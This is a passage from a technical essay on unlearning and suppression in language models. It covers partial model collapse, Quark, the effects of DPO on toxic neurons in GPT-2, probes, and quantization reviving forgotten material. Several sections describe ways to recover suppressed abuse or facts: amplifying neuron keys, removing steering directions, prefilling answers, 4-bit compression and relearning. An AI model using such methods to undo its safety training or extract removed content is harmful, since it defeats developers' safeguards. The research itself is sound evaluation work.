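On average, then, raising every accepted sample changes the weights exactly as lowering every rejected sample does. In the earlier example, a model gives a good output A with probability 0.9 and a bad output B with probability 0.1. Lowering B whenever it appeared increased A's lead by an average of 0.09η per draw. Raising A whenever it appears adds 0.1η each time, and A appears in nine draws out of ten, so the average is also 0.09η.

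A training step on the rarer kind of sample has a larger effect on the model. If a model gives a memorised address 99% of the time, one step on an acceptable answer does as much as 99 steps against the address. If an insult appears once in 10,000 answers, one step against it does at least as much as 9,999 steps on civil answers. Training on chosen samples therefore suits faults that are common on known prompts, while lowering the probability of bad samples suits rare faults, provided someone can find them.

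With more than two outputs, a single step can have odd effects. The next table uses the earlier example of a model that has written "You are" and is choosing the next word, again with η = 1.

| | "right" | "wrong" | "late" | "stupid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.010 |
| After lowering "stupid" | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After raising "right" | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.008 |
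| After raising "late" | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.013 |

Raising "right" concentrates the probabilities about as much as lowering "stupid" does, but leaves the insult four times as likely. Raising "late" even makes the insult more likely, because "right" loses so much probability. These effects average out to the small fall in the insult's probability that the equation predicts, but only over many samples.

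### Model collapse

If a model repeatedly trains on its own outputs without selection, it gradually loses variety. Researchers call this model collapse and usually treat it as a danger, since new models increasingly learn from text that older ones wrote. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, use it to make a model forget.

To see how collapse works, suppose a coin lands heads half the time, and each round consists of tossing it twice and resetting its probability of heads to the share observed. After one round, there is a one in four chance that the coin will always land heads from then on, and the same chance that it will always land tails. Both states are permanent, because once the probability of heads or tails is zero, no later toss can raise it. With two tosses per round, collapse takes two rounds on average, and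 the expected number of rounds grows linearly with the number of tosses per round.

Each round leaves the probability of heads unchanged on average, so chance alone decides which side survives. An output that starts at 1% has a 1% chance of ending up as the only one left. Training on unselected samples will therefore usually eliminate a rare fault, but it is just as likely to eliminate an equally rare good output.

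The result is different if every round also includes the same fixed set of real examples. Scholten and colleagues proved that the categories in the fixed set then survive and all the others eventually disappear. With unlimited samples, the distribution after t rounds is

p_t = (1 − c^t) p_retain + c^t p_0, with c = 1/(1 + α)

where p_0 is the starting distribution, p_retain is the distribution of the real examples, and α is their weight relative to the model's samples. At equal weight, c is one half, so ten rounds make an output that is missing from the real examples about a thousand times less likely. Nobody has to score anything.

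This dilution needs good examples for the same prompt. A developer who wants a model to forget a woman's address has a retain set of answers to other questions, but no good answer to "Where does she live?" The method for language models therefore has to choose among the model's own answers.

### Partial model collapse

Scholten and colleagues call their procedure partial model collapse. It works as follows:

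1. Sample n answers to each forget question from the current model.
2. Score each answer by how little it resembles the model's original answer. The reward r is 1 minus ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order.
3. Choose answer i with probability exp(r_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/τ), where τ controls how strongly the choice favours high rewards.
4. Take an ordinary training step to make the chosen answer more likely, along with a step on the retain set.
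5. Repeat with new samples.

In the experiments, the program simply chose the answer with the highest reward, which corresponds to a τ close to zero.

Suppose the model gives its memorised answer 99% of the time, and the program draws five samples. It chooses the memorised answer only if all five samples are that answer, which happens with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. If training reproduces this share exactly, the next three rounds bring it to 0.778, 0.285 and 0.002, so forgetting is slow at first and then sudden. Phi-1.5, the smallest model tested, followed this pattern in one run with ten samples per question, and its share of memorised answers collapsed only in the eighth pass through the data.

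Scholten and colleagues also proved that, over repeated rounds of training, the average of exp(r) for every forget question approaches its maximum and its variance approaches zero. The proof assumes that the reward r has an upper limit, that the original model gives some probability to an answer with the maximum reward, and that no question is in both the forget set and the retain set. It also assumes that each round of training reproduces the distribution of chosen answers exactly, without sampling error.

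The last assumption, that the answers to each question can be adjusted separately, is the least realistic, because a real model uses the same weights for all of them. The theorem therefore can't predict how much other knowledge will be damaged. It also describes variation in the reward, not in the text. In the ideal process, two answers with the same reward keep their relative frequencies, so a model could stop being abusive and still give many different civil replies. With few samples, chance would gradually eliminate some of those replies, as it eliminates one side of the coin.

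### Results on the invented authors

The main tests used the TOFU benchmark, where the model had to forget 400 questions, a tenth of the total. Scholten and colleagues compared partial model collapse with gradient ascent, negative preference optimization (NPO) and several other methods, trying 100 combinations of settings for each. On Phi-1.5 and Llama-3.2-3B, partial model collapse gave a clearly better trade-off between forgetting and keeping other knowledge than any of the other methods. It also did better on Gemma-3-12B, but they ran each setting only once on that model and left out NPO because of its computational demands.

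The models stopped giving the memorised answers, but their new replies were often poor. Some were invented facts or gibberish, and others were refusals such as "There is no public information". Llama usually ended its reply immediately, which earns the full reward because an empty reply shares no words with the original answer. Scholten and colleagues did not try to make the replies coherent, but they suggest adding coherence to the reward. Without such a change, the method would be poorly suited to reducing invented facts, because it can produce them itself.

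The models mostly kept their general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by one to just over two percentage points. On easy science questions, Phi-1.5's score fell from 76.2% to 68.9%, while Gemma's rose slightly. Some of the loss may come from the earlier fine-tuning that taught the models about the invented authors, since they were compared with models that had not had that fine-tuning.

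Performance on retained material was worst in the middle of training. It dropped in the same pass as the answers collapsed, then quickly recovered. A developer could therefore do more harm by stopping too soon than by continuing, unlike in a Hopfield network, where unlearning for too long does damage.

Scholten and colleagues drew 100 replies per question from Llama and kept the one closest to the truth, to find answers that ordinary use might miss. A model trained to reply "I don't know" seemed safe, but it revealed a lot when they made it begin with "The answer is:". The model treated with partial model collapse revealed almost nothing in either test. The researchers left relearning tests to future work and describe their goal as removing information from outputs, so these results do not show that the information was removed from the weights.

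### The trace of a suppressed answer

Scholten and colleagues argue that lowering the probability of a known answer can reveal it. They turned 84 of the questions about forgotten authors into multiple-choice questions and picked the option to which the treated model assigned the lowest probability. After NPO, an option with a very low probability was frequently the correct one. The options were paraphrases of the original answers, so NPO had suppressed more than the exact wording. Partial model collapse produced no such pattern.

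Training a model to avoid an answer also made the words in that answer less likely in other contexts. A model that must forget that John Doe is a carpenter should still be able to write "carpenter" elsewhere. On passages from Wikipedia, NPO lowered the probability of words from the forget set by 0.12 on average, with some probabilities falling from nearly 1 to nearly 0. After partial model collapse, the changes were small and centred on zero.

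This is good evidence that a probability can be suspiciously low, though an attacker would need a list of possible answers to exploit it. Scholten and colleagues mostly ran NPO with β between 0.05 and 0.2, where its downward pressure on a probability weakens slowly as the probability falls. A higher β might therefore leave the probability less suspiciously low.

They also present their method as better for privacy because it doesn't need the true answers. This advantage was modest in these experiments because the models' original answers matched the true ones with scores of 0.92 to 0.99. The reward function was therefore comparing samples with nearly the exact text to be forgotten, though the program never takes a training step directly against that text.

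### Quark and its reward labels

An older method, *Quark* (by Ximing Lu, Sean Welleck and colleagues), uses bad samples without training the model to make them less likely. It sorts a model's samples by reward and divides them into five equal groups, each with its own label. The model then trains on all five groups in the ordinary way, with the label placed before the text. It learns to produce text like "how are you?" after the best label and insults after the worst. The model always generates new samples from the best label, so the top group improves from round to round. A penalty keeps the model close to the original.

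Lu and colleagues treated a large version of GPT-2 and tested it on 10,000 harmless prompts, generating 25 continuations for each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to 3.5%. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, reached 4.4% but produced less fluent text. On story prompts unlike those used in training, the share fell from 61% to 1.8%. The same toxicity classifier supplied the training reward and graded these tests, so some of the gain could come from the model exploiting the classifier's mistakes. Human judges also found an improvement, rating the treated model's text less toxic in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%.

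This is suppression by design under the definitions used here. Training makes the insults more likely after the worst label, so the model must keep the ability to write them. Someone who could set the label might get the worst text on request. Deleting the bad labels after training would block that route but leave the shared weights unchanged.

*Quark* controls which kind of text the model writes but not the individual words. *CUSE* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) aims for finer control over models that handle both images and text. The model being trained writes an answer, and a frozen copy of the original, with instructions about what to withhold, supplies target probabilities for every token. Training moves the model towards those targets, most strongly on tokens whose probability falls when the relevant evidence, such as a face in a photograph, is hidden. The developer therefore decides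 which tokens gain the probability that others lose, so the model can stop naming a person but still describe their clothes. On one benchmark, *CUSE* reduced overlap with the answers to be forgotten by 33.6% compared with the strongest rival method, and preserved other answers slightly better.

### Sleep-inspired training

Several researchers took ideas from sleep in 2026, but none made a language model unlearn its dreams. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) uses dreams as training data. After reading a passage, the model writes practice texts about it. Separate copies of the model train on the most promising texts, and a text earns a reward if the copy then performs better. The model learns to write more texts like the rewarded ones. With dreaming, it answered 48.9% of questions about a passage it could no longer see, compared with 35.7% without it.

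While the model dreams, the program also switches on randomly chosen parts of the network to mix in unrelated knowledge. This is a little like Crick and Mitchison's random excitation but has the opposite purpose, since the model learns from the mixtures that turn out to be useful. Leaving out this random activation lowered performance by only about one percentage point.

*Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) uses sleep as a model for forgetting. When a text gives a series of new values for the same item, a language model may return an old one when asked for the latest. Xie's system, SleepGate, gives each earlier entry a retention score r between 0 and 1 and adds 5 log r to its attention score. If r = 0.01, the attention score drops by about 23, so the entry gets almost no attention.

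In a small model with about 800,000 weights, SleepGate retrieved the right value 99.5% of the time from a series of five and 97% from a series of ten, but only 16.5% from a series of 30. The alternatives never exceeded 18%, but they were weak baselines, since the standard model scored only 8% with just one value to remember. SleepGate forgets only entries in the current text, not lasting knowledge. Xie mentions training on the model's own dreams only as a future possibility.

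*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) tested Hoel's idea that distorted dreams prevent overfitting. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation and rewrote its text memory each night. Before each rewrite, Zou corrupted 5% to 40% of the messages, either with plausible wrong details or with passages from *Moby-Dick*. Neither kind helped the agent apply what it had learned to new tasks. Wrong details in 40% of messages lowered its recall from 76% to 60%, because the agent stored them as facts.

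The *Moby-Dick* passages did little harm. In one run that Zou inspected, the agent left them out of its memory and wrote 112 notes about corrupted content. Zou concludes that a fairer test needs a learner with less prior knowledge. The agent's weights never changed, so the experiment has no bearing on reverse learning.

Researchers still run literal reverse learning in attractor networks. *Inertial Asynchronous Computation* (2026), a study of networks that can recall sequences as well as single patterns, includes a "dreaming mode" in which the network settles and the program subtracts the final state from the connections. It does this only when the network can reach a stable state.

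### Variety, cost and damage

Experiments with reasoning models suggest that raising good samples reduces variety more than lowering bad ones does, although the two should reduce it equally if they have the same average effect. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly. Entropy collapsed most severely when the model trained only on tokens from answers that scored average or better, and it stayed high when the model trained only on tokens from answers that scored average or worse. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same contrast for open-ended questions.

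This probably happens because the equation describes only the average first step on fresh samples. Real training often takes several steps on each batch, and chance changes build up, as they do with the coin. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in long training runs to accumulated variance. *UloRL* (2025) traces the loss more specifically to further training on tokens the model already predicts with high confidence. When its training skipped those tokens in correct answers, entropy rose instead of falling. A developer may therefore be able to keep positive training and avoid much of the loss.

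Variety matters most when the model can already produce a better answer. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Training only on wrong attempts raised its first-attempt score on competition problems to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scored with the mode on. Training only on correct attempts did not improve the score. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that negative training is enough mainly where the model is already strong. On logic tasks, negative training preserved entropy but lowered accuracy.

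Choosing samples takes more computation than lowering the probability of a fixed set of answers. Partial model collapse with 20 passes and ten samples for each of 400 questions requires 80,000 generated answers, of which the model trains on 8,000. NPO can reuse the same 400 answers throughout. The extra computation was manageable at this scale, with runs taking about 20 minutes for Llama and 200 minutes for Gemma on one high-end chip. It would be much greater for long answers, or for a behaviour that could appear after almost any prompt.

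Both approaches need a scorer. Negative training can penalise good answers by mistake, while choosing the highest-scoring sample favours any answer the scorer wrongly rates highly, such as Llama's empty replies. However, partial model collapse and *Quark* only need to rank answers, so nobody has to set an exact cutoff for what is acceptable.

Training on chosen samples is safer than punishing bad ones in one respect, because its updates shrink as the model becomes certain of the chosen answer. It can still damage other abilities, especially with a fixed set of examples. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model trained on answers collected at the start learned less about programming and forgot more of its earlier skills than one trained on its own current answers.

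The effects of gentler training also don't necessarily last longer. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that unlearning with NPO and similar losses generally withstood retraining on the forgotten material better than teaching a model to refuse.

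## What the weights still hold after the behaviour stops

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for signs that training removed a behaviour or only suppressed it. They have studied toxic language in GPT-2 most closely, using negative examples that came largely from the model.

### Looking inside a model

For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into scores for the next token. Attention supplies part of what each layer adds, and a large set of neurons supplies the rest:

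contribution of the neurons = Σ_i m_i v_i, where m_i = σ(k_i · x)

Here x is the hidden state. Each neuron has a key k_i, which determines how strongly x activates it, and a value v_i, which it adds when active. The function σ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero.

Suppose a neuron's value makes swear words more likely. Training could change the value so that the neuron no longer promotes swearing, or change the hidden states that reach the neuron so that it rarely switches on. In the second case, the neuron could still promote swearing if something switched it on again.

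Researchers use several tools to tell these cases apart. A probe, or small classifier, can show that the hidden states contain information such as whether a text is toxic, though the model may not use it. Comparing the weights before and after training measures how much they changed but not what effect the change has. To find that out, researchers switch parts of the network on or off, or copy activity from one model into another (activation patching).

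### GPT-2 trained against toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They trained a probe on 561,808 online comments, and it identified toxic ones with 94% accuracy. The probe is a direction in the space of hidden states, so they could search for neurons whose value vectors point the same way, and they selected 128. Several of these promoted swear words, and one promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

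GPT-2 continued 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke abuse, and an automated service rated the toxicity of its continuations from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.453. Subtracting a single toxic value from the last hidden state lowered the score to 0.305, which confirms that these neurons can affect the output.

They then applied DPO with 24,576 pairs of continuations, one toxic and one harmless. Training levelled off after about 6,000 pairs. Toxicity fell to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

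The weights hardly changed. Lee and colleagues compared each set of weights with its earlier version using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Every score was above 0.99, including those for the toxic neurons. However, the toxic neurons now switched on less, because tiny changes across the earlier layers had together shifted the hidden state away from their keys.

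Lee and colleagues reversed the effect of DPO without further training. They chose the seven neurons whose values best matched the probe and multiplied their keys by ten, so that a weaker match would switch them on. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. By the definition used here, DPO had suppressed the abuse rather than removed it.

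This reversal is less informative about how DPO worked, because making seven neurons that promote abusive output ten times as sensitive would probably make an untreated model more abusive too. The experiment shows that the neurons still function, but not that reducing their activity was the main cause of the improvement.

### Were the toxic examples GPT-2's own?

GPT-2 wrote both halves of every pair, starting from sentences in Wikipedia. For the harmless half, it always chose its most probable token. For the toxic half, Lee and colleagues used PPLM, a method that adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, pushing the text towards whatever a classifier looks for. The classifier here was the toxicity probe. In the ideal case, PPLM produces a text y with probability

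p(y | toxic) ∝ p(y) p(toxic | y)

where p(y) is the model's ordinary probability. RePULSe's target has the same form. The toxic texts are therefore self-generated only in a loose sense. GPT-2 supplied the words, but with a push it would not normally receive, and nobody drew new examples as the model changed.

The push does not seem to have produced text that the model would rate as very unlikely. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset with GPT-2 Small. The model's average uncertainty on the toxic continuations was equivalent to choosing between about 18 equally likely tokens at each step, compared with about 28 on ordinary Wikipedia text. This is reassuring because squeezing is worst when training lowers the probability of very unlikely outputs, although an average can hide a few improbable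 insults.

### Many neurons, each changing a little

The follow-up *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, tested whether lower activity in toxic neurons explains the improvement. The researchers took an untreated model and set its 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. If this lower activity explained the improvement, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it did with DPO.

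| Toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| With 256 toxic neurons at their DPO levels | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| With all neurons that became less toxic at their DPO levels | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

(A different program rated toxicity here, so the scores are not comparable with those in the first study.)

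The 256 neurons accounted for between 2.5% and 24% of the effect, and small shifts throughout the network accounted for the rest. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more, so the improvement was the difference between two large, opposite changes. Some of the helpful neurons had values that point away from toxicity, and DPO made these neurons more active.

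Setting all the helpful neurons to their DPO levels reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, and in two models much more. This is partly because Yang and colleagues' selection left out every neuron that DPO had shifted the wrong way. In a second test, which did not depend on the DPO-trained model, they adjusted 55% of the neurons by 1% each, turning down those that promote toxicity and turning up those that reduce it. GPT-2's toxicity score fell to 0.203 and Llama's to 0.241, as low as with DPO, though Llama's continuations matched real text less well than before.

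The first account is still right that DPO barely changed the neurons' values in any of the four models, and that the models kept the underlying ability to be abusive. Its claim that a small group of neurons explains the improvement does not hold up. This is consistent with the reversal experiment, because turning up seven neurons can be enough to bring abuse back even if turning them down is not enough to prevent it.

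Yang and colleagues apparently trained all four models on the pairs GPT-2 wrote. The negatives for Llama, Gemma and Mistral therefore came from another model, yet the changes were spread out in the same way. A model's own samples may be better for choosing what to suppress, but they don't appear to change how DPO works inside the network.

### Whether other methods reach deeper

DPO keeps the model close to its starting point, which may be why the weights moved so little. Gradient ascent has no such restraint, but its effects can be just as shallow. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied it to Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, to make it forget a set of research abstracts and code. After one unlearning request at a low learning rate, accuracy on this material fell from 78.9% to 65.4%, but the structure of the hidden states stayed almost identical in every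 layer. They explain that a small change near the output can greatly alter token probabilities while leaving everything before it intact.

After 100 successive unlearning requests, accuracy collapsed at all three learning rates, but the hidden states changed far more at the highest rate. At the two lower rates, accuracy fell to 16.8% and 9.1%, and the hidden states moved by an average distance of about 10 and 12. At the highest rate, accuracy fell to almost zero and the distance was about 133. Brief retraining restored the first two models but not the third. However, the third had also lost nearly all its accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep, so the large internal change was general damage.

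Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, developed a test aimed at particular facts. It uses the invented authors of the TOFU benchmark and three models: one that knows all the authors, one that never saw those to be forgotten, and one that has undergone unlearning. At each layer, they copy hidden states into the fully informed model and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer falls. The score for a layer is

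erasure = (fall with states from the unlearned model) / (fall with states from the never-taught model)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. For example, if states from the never-taught model lower the log-probability by 1.3 and those from the unlearned model lower it by 0.3, the fact is only 23% erased at that layer. The overall score gives more weight to layers where the never-taught model causes a larger fall.

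They applied the test to 150 models, all built from a Llama model with about 1 billion weights using eight methods. A cutoff score of 0.77 best separated models that had seen the facts from models that had not. The next table gives scores for six of the methods, each at the settings that did best on ordinary tests.

| Method | How it works | Erasure score |
|---|---|---|
| IdkNLL | Teaches the model to answer "I don't know" | 0.25 |
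| GradDiff | Gradient ascent, with ordinary training on a retain set | 0.52 |
| NPO | Gradient ascent that eases off | 0.62 |
| RMU | Pushes hidden states for the forget set towards random values | 0.67 |
| SimNPO | NPO without the comparison to the starting model | 0.74 |
| AltPO | Lowers the old answer and raises plausible alternatives | 0.82 |

RMU works directly on the hidden states, but it did not go deeper than every method that works on outputs. The settings mattered about as much as the method, since a higher learning rate raised NPO's score by 0.2. A high score is good only if the model still works, because scores are capped at 1 and a badly damaged model can get the same score as a perfectly treated one.

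In the model trained to say "I don't know", erasure also depended on the type of question. In one version, it reached 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but stayed below 0.05 for names and book titles. "I don't know" partly contradicts "yes" but has little to do with a person's name, so the model could learn to say it without changing what it had stored about the name.

### Hidden information and failed probes

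A probe can miss information that is still there. Lee, Kim and Jo examined a model that had apparently forgotten that an author wrote "historical fiction". Reading the hidden states through the model's own output layer, a common shortcut, gave an erasure score of 0.80, but patching them into the informed model gave 0.21. Unlearning had probably distorted the hidden states so that the output layer could no longer decode them directly, but the informed model's later layers still could. Kaleem's mismatch between probes and relearning is another reason for caution about probes.

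Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, built stronger probes by training a new output layer for each layer of the model. They trained the probes on 80% of the questions to be forgotten and tested them on the other 20%, so the probes could not memorise the test answers. Across three benchmarks, the probes generally recovered more than appeared in the treated models' answers. Asked when a television presenter had hosted a party, a model treated with NPO answered 2004, but the probe on an earlier layer gave the correct year, 2005. RMU had done well against simpler probes, but these probes recovered a good deal from the hidden states of models treated with it.

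A model can hold information without expressing it because adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 7, 6 and 5. If moving the hidden state in some direction adds the same amount to every score, information stored along that direction has no effect on the next token. Reisizadeh and colleagues used this to prove that a model's output can reveal nothing while its last hidden state holds as much information as we like. The theorem shows that this is possible, but not that unlearning methods usually work this way.

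The same argument limits what a successful probe can prove. Information that no later calculation uses cannot produce a bad answer unless somebody changes the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* accordingly treats suppression as a defence against people who can only send ordinary prompts. The remaining information may also have a legitimate use. A model that moderates comments has to recognise abuse, so a toxicity probe should work on its hidden states even if the model never writes anything abusive.

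A probe trained on the forgotten material may learn some of that material itself. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests add so much new information to the model that they may hide successful unlearning. Running the same probe on a model that never saw the material would show how much of the score comes from the test.

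### Reversing the internal shift

If training suppresses abuse by shifting the hidden states, removing the shift should bring the abuse back. Sepahvand and colleagues tested this on models treated with five methods. For each layer, they calculated the average difference between the original and treated models' hidden states on toxic text. They then removed that direction from the treated model's hidden states as it generated text, without changing its weights.

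The methods included DPO, NPO, RMU, circuit breakers (which disrupt internal activity associated with harmful text) and the paper's own method, REPO. REPO trains a classifier to tell toxic from harmless tokens by their hidden states, and trains the language model so that the classifier can't tell them apart, while keeping the model's predictions on harmless text the same. REPO changed the weights considerably more than DPO or NPO, mainly in the second half of the network.

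| Method | GPT-2 Medium, treated | GPT-2 Medium, direction removed | Gemma 2B, treated | Gemma 2B, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.315 | 0.244 | 0.248 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.335 | 0.439 | 0.442 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.525 | 0.356 | 0.357 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.335 | 0.412 | 0.415 |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.308 | 0.215 | 0.217 |

Before treatment, toxicity was 0.513 for GPT-2 and 0.486 for Gemma. In GPT-2, removing the direction undid all of the improvement from RMU and about a third of the improvement from DPO, NPO and REPO. REPO's larger changes to the weights gave it no advantage over DPO on this test. In Gemma, removing the direction made almost no difference for any method. The abuse may have been harder to recover in Gemma, or the change may have been too complicated for a single direction per layer to capture.

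Such a direction can sometimes reverse the unlearning of facts as well. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes steering an unlearned model back along the direction in which unlearning had moved it. This recovered the knowledge without retraining, and the recovery also carried over from one language to others.

### Spurious states that can form again

Anyone who knows a Hopfield network's connections can check whether a spurious state is still a fixed point by adding up each unit's input. A language model has no equally definite test, because every text keeps some probability and a huge number of texts count as abuse.

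Even in a Hopfield network, a spurious state can disappear while its causes remain. In the earlier example with three stored patterns, 50 dreams in each of the four mixtures left the mixtures' weakest units with no input to hold them, but the memories survived. Storing the three memories again at a tenth of the normal strength adds 0.05 to the input of those units, and all four mixtures become fixed points again, although nobody has stored a mixture.

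Unlearning had changed the connections a lot by then. Their cosine similarity with the original connections was about 0.87, compared with more than 0.99 for GPT-2's weights after DPO. The size of a change in the weights is therefore a poor guide to whether an unwanted state can return. We can calculate exactly how much new learning would bring the state back in the Hopfield network, but researchers have to retrain a language model to find out.

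## Whether the behaviour comes back

To test whether a behaviour has been removed, researchers usually try ordinary prompts first, then unusual ones. Retraining the model is the most demanding test, and it usually comes last.

### Ordinary and unusual prompts

Finding no faults in a test on ordinary prompts only loosely limits how often they might still occur. If a model's true rate of abuse is p, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 10,000 answers without abuse, the rate could therefore still be about one in 3,300.

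The result also depends on which ordinary prompt the model is given. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, trained a model to forget a set of BBC news articles, using NPO and ordinary training on a retain set. Given the start of an article, the treated model reproduced almost none of the rest, scoring 0.3 out of 100 for overlap with the real text. But it scored 46.1 on questions about the articles' content, compared with 63.9 before unlearning and 33.1 for a model that had never seen them. It therefore kept about 40% of the improvement on these questions that came from seeing the articles.

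Unusual prompts recover more of what a model was meant to forget. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites earlier work in which changing the format of the questions got Harry Potter facts out of a model that had supposedly forgotten them. It also cites a case where RMU, which scrambles a model's hidden states on the forget set, withstood many automated attacks but not ones that people wrote by hand. Such tests can show that a model has kept the information, but a model that passes them may still have it, because nobody can try every prompt.

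In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to make a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights forget the names of invented authors from the TOFU benchmark. With enough training, the model stopped giving the names when asked. But when the researchers supplied the stock opening of the answer, the model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time.

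All these models were trained to forget examples that someone gave them. For models trained against their own unwanted samples, there is little evidence beyond RePULSe's encouraging result on ten prompts.

### Compressing the weights

Compression can undo unlearning even though nobody intends it to. To run a model on cheaper hardware, developers often store each weight with fewer bits, which they call quantization. In a simple version with N bits, every weight moves to the nearest multiple of

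Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where max|w| is the largest weight in the group. If the largest weight is 1, the multiples are 0.125 apart with 4 bits and about 0.008 apart with 8. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.300 to 0.310. With 8 bits, the old and new values become 0.297 and 0.313, so the change survives. With 4 bits both become 0.25, and the change disappears.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on the Harry Potter novels. The next table shows how closely each model's continuations matched the real text, out of 100.

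| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty for changed predictions on the retain set | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent, ordinary training on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO, penalty for changed predictions on the retain set | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
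| NPO, ordinary training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Across the novels and the news articles, methods that protected the model's other abilities left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit compression. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such methods change the weights too little. They tried a higher learning rate, applied only to the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. This largely prevented the knowledge from returning, but sometimes badly damaged other abilities.

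The 2024 explanation was incomplete, because small changes can survive coarse rounding if enough weights share them. Suppose every weight moves by 0.01 and is then rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.125. About 8% of the weights cross a boundary between two multiples and jump by 0.125, so the average change is still 0.01.

In *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) traced much of the problem to rounding during unlearning. Many training programs store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which spaces larger numbers further apart. Near 0.02, the available numbers are about 0.00012 apart. A typical unlearning step moves a weight by about 0.00001, so the program rounds the result back to the original value, however many times it repeats the step. Weights near 0.001 can move because the gaps there are smaller. In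 the training program that Zhang and colleagues used, 83% of the weights never changed, and nearly all the movement was in weights below about 0.004. Coarse 4-bit formats turn weights that small into zero or nearly zero, whether or not unlearning changed them.

To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only the rounding. The program rounded up or down at random, with odds that make the result right on average, instead of always choosing the nearest available number. A step of 0.00001 then moves a weight near 0.02 about one time in twelve. They trained Llama 2 to forget news articles and stopped before it had forgotten too much. Compressing the model to 4 bits raised its score for reproducing the articles from 9.1 to 34.0 with the usual rounding, but only from 10.8 to 12.8 with random rounding. A model that had never seen the articles scored 20.0 with or without compression.

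Five of the seven public unlearning programs the researchers checked use the faulty rounding by default on a single chip, so it may have affected many published results. With the fix, weights can change too much, and some models lost much of their other knowledge until the researchers adjusted the learning rate. The coarsest compression still recovered some text, while finer 4-bit schemes recovered little even with the faulty rounding. The experiments used two or three training runs per setting.

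Other researchers have designed unlearning methods to withstand compression. Unlearning with *KUDA* (2026) largely survived 4-bit and 8-bit compression, and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports less recovery of the unlearned material under two common 4-bit schemes. This is useful for anyone who releases compressed models, but unlearning can survive compression because the weights moved far enough to withstand rounding, even if the model can still relearn the material quickly.

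### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Relearning tests are ambiguous when they retrain and test a model on the same forgotten facts. If the model then knows them, the retraining may have uncovered old knowledge or taught the facts again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

They start from a strict definition, under which the weights after unlearning should carry no information about the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had completely unlearned the date should have ended up with the same weights, apart from chance differences in training.

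Nobody can measure that directly in a large model, so they use an approximation. They divide the forgotten facts into five groups of 157, chosen so that knowing some facts doesn't help anyone guess the rest. After unlearning all five, they fine-tune the model on four groups and test it on the fifth. Any knowledge of the fifth group beyond guessing must already have been in the weights. They report

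recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

with both models fine-tuned on the same four groups first.

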